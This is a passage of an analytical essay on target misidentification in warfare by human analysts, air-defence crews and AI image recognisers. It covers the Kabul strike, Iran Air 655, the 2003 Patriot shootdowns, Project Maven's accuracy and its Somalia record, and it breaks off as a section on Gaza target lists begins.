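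A less practised viewer may sometimes do better. Khan told Democracy Now! (2021) about an official from USAID, the US aid agency, who recognised what military analysts had explained away. Khan's source thought the official could do this because she knew conditions on the ground and hadn't sat through so many of the analysts' assessments. This is one anecdote, but it fits the Kabul case, where reporters who interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues established the truth. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the Times published their findings.

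Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The full report is classified. Said found no violation of law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information with the strike cell and its supporting teams, and better assessment of whether civilians are present. These recommendations apply only to urgent, defensive strikes in cities.

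Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that similar incidents had already produced the same recommendations many times. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects to the narrow scope and argues that the case raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. In August 2022, the Pentagon announced a wider plan that included training on cognitive bias and new civilian-protection staff. It later cut the number of those staff.

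### How often people misidentify targets

The error in Kabul was far from unique. Misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper by Larry Lewis for the US Joint Staff. The paper doesn't give a percentage. Troops often fired in self-defence at people whose behaviour looked hostile, such as men digging beside a road. Lewis noted that the military had worked hard to reduce collateral damage but had given less attention to misidentification.

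The best available figures come from Khan's 2021 investigation for The New York Times, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Khan obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, and misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases in its records. At the casualty sites that the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In 37 per cent of the credible cases at those sites, the military failed to detect civilians at all.

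Much of the gap probably comes from how the military investigated. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Mostly they reviewed the video again. In January 2017 an American strike killed 16 people in three family homes in Mosul that had been mistaken for a headquarters for foreign fighters. The military reviewed 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of casualties. It acknowledged the deaths in 2020, after years of follow-up by the Times.

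That strike was also planned in advance. In the Times's sample, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far ahead as in urgent ones, so time pressure alone can't explain it, though it may have contributed in Kabul.

The newspaper's figures have their own weaknesses. The archive holds fewer than half of the military's assessments. Reporters could not draw a random sample in a war zone, and they could find both the exact impact point and witnesses for only 35 of the credible cases.

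All of these percentages are shares of the strikes that harmed civilians. Converting them to rates per strike requires the share of all strikes that harmed civilians, and estimates of that share vary widely. Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that the US-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or 0.6 per cent. Common Dreams (2017) reported that Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq and found that one strike in five had killed a civilian.

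Multiplying the two official figures suggests that people misidentified a target and harmed civilians in about one strike in 4,000. The two sets of findings from the ground suggest about one in 30. Neither is a proper estimate, because the figures cover different places and periods, but the second rate is more than 100 times the first.

Both also omit any misidentification that killed nobody, such as a strike on an empty house. Testers can count every mistake software makes on a set of labelled images, but nobody has such a count for human observers in war. Comparing a machine's test results with the official human record would therefore make the humans look better than they are.

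## Air defence: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have minutes at most and see only a symbol on a screen, whereas the analysts in the Kabul case had eight hours and live video. For decades these crews have therefore relied on computers to help them judge what the symbol stands for. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, even though the ship's computer held accurate data about it. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down a British jet and an American one after the computer misclassified both.

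### How the computer sorts aircraft

A radar measures where an object is, and software joins successive measurements into a track with a speed, height and course. Aircraft also carry a transponder, a radio that replies to coded signals from the ground or a ship. Armed forces call this system IFF, for identification friend or foe. Its Mode II is for military aircraft, but any aircraft can reply in Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

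The software in these cases compared every track with fixed criteria that engineers had written for each kind of threat. A hypothetical rule might classify as a missile anything that dives towards the battery at high speed without an IFF reply. A friendly jet that fits the rule would also be classified as a missile.

Kahn and colleagues describe similar levels of automation in the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system and the Army's land-based Patriot. Operators can identify every track themselves, let the software pick out the threats and then decide whether to fire, or let the software fire unless somebody stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identification even when the software could do it, and warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

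### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airport, and US commanders had told their ships that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. The commanders had also warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark.

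The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar and IFF data second by second. The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away. The airliner climbed steadily, and its transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III from take-off until the missiles hit.

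One operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. About three minutes after take-off, he saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14.

He had probably read a real signal from the wrong aircraft. His indicator picked up replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow a target. He had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The main Aegis system, which matches replies to tracks, never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

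Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of Captain Will Rogers. One officer jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The regional commander agreed to an attack if the Vincennes warned the aircraft first. He had no live data link to the ship and could not check the identification himself.

Flight 655 did not answer any of the nine warnings. Only four were on the civilian distress frequency, and the investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. They also found the wording ambiguous, because a pilot who heard a warning could not easily tell which aircraft it was for.

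### The aircraft that seemed to descend

As the airliner came closer, crew members began to report that it was descending. The table compares the ship's data with what some of them later remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Height in the ship's data | Heights that crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
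| 10 nautical miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet; 10,000 feet and falling |
| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet; 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may come from after the attack. The investigators noticed that the airliner's falling wreckage did pass through 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

That can't explain the reports before the launch. The tactical information coordinator, who helped keep the captain's team updated, testified that he had reported the aircraft descending at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. Fogarty's team suggested that he had confused altitude with distance on his display, or that he had read out only distances, which were falling, and listeners had taken them for altitudes. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted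 the data to fit. The analysts in Kabul similarly interpreted an aid worker's errands as part of a bomb plot.

The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the reports in a few seconds. The large screens could not show altitude, but the small display on each console did. He passed on the reports without looking at his display, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies him as Commander Lustig. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, issued him a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense later withdrew.

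Lustig was also handling radio reports about both the air threat and the gunboats, and the investigators thought this made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew made a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment to the floor.

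Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not using radar, which an attacking fighter might do. The first report that the aircraft was descending reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. He turned the firing key just after 10:24. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

### Would the right data have stopped the shot?

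Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the crew's errors had been critical. The track would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker could use Mode III as a disguise. Even at its true height, the aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal.

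Crowe was right about the transponder code, because Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes followed airline routes. His argument about height is weaker, because Fogarty's team listed height among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

The crew also had some reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to commercial aircraft. But those figures leave out the many airliners that nobody had reason to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in one week that July.

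The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, could have provided a better check. It was tracking the same airliner, which some of its crew took for a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides judged the airliner to be no threat, partly because of its height and lack of radar emissions. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship. Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) reports, based on Rogers's account, that nobody passed the captain's judgement on to the Vincennes.

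### The captain's question about track 4474

Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School also includes Rogers's explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The Sides detected the same aircraft and entered it in the ships' shared data network as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the crew.

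According to Rogers, another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship joined the network and brought that track with it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and got data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Parts of this account are well supported. The airliner's track number did change, and the tapes show that an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that number belonged to something 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. That might explain why one man remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was at 8,400.

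The question and the answer are harder to establish because nobody recorded the crew's conversations with one another. The evidence for both is what Rogers recalled in talks and interviews between 1990 and 1992. He had an obvious stake in the explanation, and he reviewed parts of the thesis.

Dotterway found that the recorded heights and distances fit one flight path almost perfectly without the reading for track 4474. Omitting it strengthens their correlation from −0.29 to −0.997. This shows that the reading came from a different aircraft, which was already obvious from its distance, but not that anyone mistook one aircraft for the other.

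The timing also counts against the explanation. Fogarty's team concluded that the heights reported to Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45, which conflicts with a false answer at 20 miles. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up and, by the recorded times, before the tactical information coordinator began the reports of falling height that preceded the launch. The change of number may have added to the early confusion, but it explains those last reports poorly.

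### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 Iraq war to stop ballistic missiles. The crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 am on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no reply and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, killing both airmen.

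The software had applied its criteria correctly. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would also have carried some risk, because they might not have covered a missile that intelligence didn't know Iraq had.

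Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general, with little attention to Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting can be a check because it produces new evidence, as the artillery observer's first rounds do.

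The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, so they were less likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

### Why the identification signals failed

Coalition aircraft in Iraq used several IFF codes, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a failed power supply. The navigator had set the switches correctly, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

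The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as one of the causes. Having the codes might not have prevented the shootdown, though, because a power failure could have disabled both modes, and two codes from one transponder are not independent checks if they share a power supply.

The transponder's Mode 4 had passed a ground crew test before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The airmen had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew the IFF had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

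The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so if just one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply, those aircraft would outnumber missiles by more than 40 to one. A missing reply would then be weak evidence that a target was an enemy, and identification would have to rely mostly on the flight-path criteria.

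In April another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Board attributes one of the two shootdowns to the software misclassifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile. That aircraft was evidently the F/A-18, because the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what the second crew saw or how long they had. It says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

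In a third incident, another American fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot system that had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

### People who approved the computer's choice

Kahn and colleagues report that in at least some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. One researcher they quote concluded that operators nominally in charge had in effect ceded control to the machine. Another argued that a semi-automatic system run by poorly trained staff is effectively fully automatic. Critics also faulted the Army's training for relying on rote drills when crews needed practice in judgement.

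The Defense Science Board likewise found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Board still considered Patriot a substantial success in missile defence. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Counting the two friendly aircraft shot down, nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. That rate is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears. A pilot about to take off would be more interested in the rate for all coalition flights, which was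 about one in 20,000.

### Opposite mistakes

The Patriot crews in 2003 needed to doubt the computer's classification more. The Vincennes crew in 1988 would have done better to trust their computer, because it had the correct altitude and they acted on a false one. The Vincennes already had much of the human involvement that the Defense Science Board later wanted for Patriot. Several people worked on the identification, and the captain hesitated before he fired.

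The contrast has limits. Aegis displayed a height and a code, and people had to work out what they meant, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they say that it identified the airliner as civilian. Crowe pointed out in his review for the US Department of Defense that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The F-14 error itself began when a sailor trusted a piece of equipment, the indicator that was still pointed at the airport. A general instruction to trust the machine would not have told him which display to believe.

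The more specific remedies avoid this problem. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at showing height on the large screen and making the IFF indicator follow the selected track automatically. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, and tighter criteria would have helped the Patriot crew that saw the Tornado, regardless of how much either crew trusted computers.

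It takes experiments to show how often crews trust a computer too much or too little, but the two disasters do show that the risk of hesitating varies. When there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile, a Patriot crew that waits a little longer is usually waiting for a friendly aircraft to pass. In a heavy missile attack, the same delay could let a missile through, and the Defense Science Board accepted that largely automatic operation would then be necessary.

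## Project Maven and image recognition in the reporting chain

The Patriot software classified aircraft by criteria that engineers had written down, so investigators could later see why a landing Tornado had met them. An image recogniser learns from pictures that people have labelled, so if it marks a farm lorry as a missile launcher, nobody can look up the rule it followed.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, brought recognisers of this kind into the American reporting chain. Its budget is classified and its records are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so much of what the public knows comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality but wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

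### From drone video to a map of targets

American drones were filming more video than people could watch. Even with five people at one screen all day, analysts missed a lot, Manson said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, proposed using software to search the video. A startup trained a demonstration model for $120,000 that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense approved the project.

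According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the first image recognisers went to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software judged each video frame separately, so it could find a man in one frame and lose him in the next, which made its marks flicker on and off. It also marked far too many things. The analysts soon stopped using it, and the special operations troops disconnected it.

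Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts. They experimented with details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked somebody hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

A recogniser with that error rate can still be useful. If an analyst checks every mark, a false one takes a few seconds to dismiss, and a correct one may reveal a person everybody missed. The same software would be dangerous if troops fired at whatever it marked.

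The early labels were also crude. Some objects covered only three pixels, and Microsoft, one of the contractors, gave up on finer categories and labeled objects only as people or vehicles, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Maven's backers had hoped to distinguish men, women and children. An analyst who gets only the label "person" still has to do all of the positive identification.

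One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. AI might have helped a little, since a recogniser that marks people could have drawn attention to the child who was visible two minutes before the launch. But the main mistake was to take an aid worker for a bomber, and a correct label on his car would not have corrected that mistake.

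Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data company, then developed the Maven Smart System, which shows the recognisers' detections on a digital map with many other kinds of data. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, began testing it for targeting in 2020. The military has used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and it now also includes language models. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that the system's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

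### Where a person confirms

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the corps developed its version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The steps from a detection to a strike are roughly these:

1. Collecting. The software puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other feeds on one map. Manson put the number of feeds at about 179. Nobody confirms anything yet.

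2. Detecting. Recognisers highlight images that seem to contain military objects. An intelligence analyst reviews them, which is the first human confirmation.

3. Choosing. The object becomes a dot on the map with details such as its coordinates and elevation. Staff decide whether it is a lawful and valid target and how urgent it is. This is the second confirmation.

4. Approving. The software can suggest a weapon, and it passes the request to the chain of command. A commander gives the third confirmation.

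5. Firing and assessing. A unit attacks, and analysts examine the damage and can record it in the same system.

Three people may therefore approve a strike, but only the analyst in the second step has to compare the label with the image. The others can rely on the analyst's judgement without opening the image.

Even the comparison can become a formality. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be automation bias, or the detections could all have been obviously correct. A record of the clicks would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require adding known false alarms to the queue and counting how many the officer accepted.

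### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

The claim describes output and speed, but not what proportion of the targets were correct. Probasco calls it a measure of efficiency and explains that the corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The corps also made the comparison through exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Mistakes in exercises don't kill civilians, and the organisers can know where the real targets are.

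The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. His baseline and Probasco's differ by a factor of at least 20, although Sankar was apparently describing planned targets and Probasco's figure is for a cell that handled urgent ones.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to attack one. Twenty people would have 1,200 working minutes in that hour, or 72 seconds per decision. If three different people had to confirm each decision, each would have 24 seconds. In that time a person could recognise a tank in a clear image, but could not find out whether a walled compound is still a headquarters.

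A smaller staff does not necessarily check targets less well. Probasco writes that without Maven, staff collect the data, request permission and match weapons to targets by hand, with plenty of room for error. Software that copies coordinates correctly removes one kind of mistake, and staff could spend the time it saves looking at the pictures. The staffing figures don't show whether the corps used the time that way.

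### How accurate were the recognisers?

The best-known test results come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Military Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no human figure for those conditions, in which people would presumably also do worse.

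Older results varied just as much with the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson found that the first generation of models scored below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. An investigation by The Intercept cites those figures, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of it, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

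The meaning of "accuracy" in these reports is unclear. A score of 60 per cent could mean that the software found 60 per cent of the objects, or that 60 per cent of its labels were right. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms the software would produce in a search of open country, where real targets are rare.

The scores also don't measure how well people and software work together. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6 per cent of objects (0.16 × 0.40). If Maven also failed on every object the analysts got wrong, the figure would be 16 per cent, and Maven could not correct any of the analysts' errors.

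All of these figures are old, and Manson told Democracy Now! that the early failures do not represent current algorithms, which have improved. No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public, although the number of users doubled in 2026. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson called for concrete examples of where the algorithms are and are not reliable, and said that a promise of human decision-making was not enough.

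### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

A 2021 Air Force test shows why a recogniser's own confidence score can't replace such figures. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program, not identified as part of Maven, that had worked well under perfect conditions. Its first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

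An officer who got 100 reports from this program, each marked 90 per cent, would expect ten errors, but about 75 of the reports would be wrong. The officer cannot detect this from the score, because the same model, trained on the same pictures, produces both the score and the label. When new pictures do not resemble the training pictures, both can be wrong together, which is the kind of shared error described earlier.

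Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. Suitable data can be hard to get because armed forces have far more images from overhead than from other angles, and they can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles whenever they like. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, which may help, but only if they resemble what the sensor will record.

Soldiers can catch this kind of failure without spotting every false label if they check the recogniser's overall performance as well as its individual reports. Probasco describes soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy.

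Checking the software's labels is easier in an exercise, where soldiers can find out within hours what the targets were. In a war, they may never learn what a blurred shape was, especially after they have destroyed it. To check the labels there, they would need a steady supply of known objects seen through the same sensor in the same weather.

### Snow and camouflage in Ukraine

The first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 again tested how well Maven's recognisers coped with change. They had not learned to deal with snow, or with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. American staff gathered more satellite images, used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training material, and asked companies such as Microsoft to retrain the algorithms overnight.

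By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was often sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name that avoided calling them targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces hit one mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it. A Ukrainian officer told Manson that the effect of the later, upgraded system was "huge", according to David's review of the book in the Literary Review.

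These figures again measure output and don't show how many of the 267 points the Americans had identified correctly. However, Ukrainian forces made their own decision to fire, and the locations they received were slightly imprecise. If they therefore had to find the object again with their own drones, this added a check based on new evidence, even if the locations were imprecise for political reasons.

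Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is less impressed by automatic recognition. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives, in which vehicles are out in the open. His figure is a developer's estimate, not the result of a controlled test. It doesn't contradict the American successes, because a launcher that has to move and fire is harder to hide than a vehicle under a net.

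Matviyuk's company leaves the final decision to an operator to avoid hitting civilians, as does every other Ukrainian drone company that Military Times spoke to. The operator can stop an attack on a false alarm, but this check doesn't catch camouflaged targets that the software has missed. To find those, someone has to keep searching the unmarked parts of the picture, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

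American efforts to put recognisers on drones have also struggled. Manson told Bateman that adapted Maven algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer but were difficult to fit to many types of drone. Some planners would accept more errors at sea than in a city because they expect merchant ships to have had time to leave a declared war zone, so most of the remaining vessels would be hostile. That would raise the share of correct reports without any improvement in the software, but the planners' assumption about which ships had left would then matter as much as the recogniser.

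### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press.

Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the men's vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Barakat's account to the broadcaster NPR with what Manson's book revealed about Maven's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results.

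On this account, the recogniser correctly reported a vehicle that people had missed, and a tester would count the detection as a success. The mistake came in the next step, when somebody decided that the vehicle was a threat, so more accurate vehicle detection would not have prevented it.

The detection may have made that step harder. The observers had not noticed the vehicle before Maven detected it, and without Maven the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Because the observers had not followed the vehicle, they could not know that it had come from an olive press. The analysts in Kabul misread the driver's movements even after watching them for eight hours. Here the commander had to judge a vehicle approaching a raid in the dark, probably with very little time.

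If the vehicle had been carrying fighters, the same alert might have saved the raiders' lives. People do miss real dangers, as with the person in the bushes in Somalia. The military has not published the facts that matter most, which are whether anyone looked at the vehicle after the alert and what they could see.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether Maven made strikes more or less harmful overall. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records reports of civilian harm, tried to find out for Somalia. They compared alleged American strikes there in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The table gives the counts from Bot Mutiny's summary and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

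| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

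The rise in the rate is also uncertain because it rests on small counts, about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If every strike in the four years had the same chance of harming civilians, a gap at least this large would appear by luck about a quarter of the time.

American rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that strikes increased dramatically after the designation, which came nine months before Maven reached the country. Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the greater harm per strike.

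The dates also weaken the comparison. The "before" period includes nine months under the new rules, and the "after" period includes the time when troops had disconnected Maven. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Data collection also changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If Airwars searched more thoroughly from then on, recorded deaths could have risen in the second half of the "after" period without any change in the strikes.

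The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from the available cases. Its more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion and count against confident claims, such as a Palantir spokesperson's statement that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures are also consistent with Maven making strikes slightly safer while the looser rules made them more dangerous.

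Maven could also have increased the number of deaths without making more mistakes per strike. One of its purposes is to find more targets faster. If commanders attack twice as many targets and the error rate stays the same, they will make twice as many errors.

A newer comparison would be even harder because US Africa Command, which has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

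## Machine-made target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described software that used phone data, contacts and other intelligence to estimate whether a man belonged to an armed group. Image recognition software can label a vehicle in a picture, but it cannot determine membership that way. The officers say the army bombed people in their homes largely on the basis of those estimates. The army denies using AI in this way.

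The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. By December 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 deaths in the territory. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and the Israeli army disputes its data.

Accounts of the war often mix up two Israeli systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender, according to anonymous officers, scored people. Most public information about both systems comes from official statements and from these officers, who could face prosecution in Israel for describing military technology without permission.

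### Gospel recommends places

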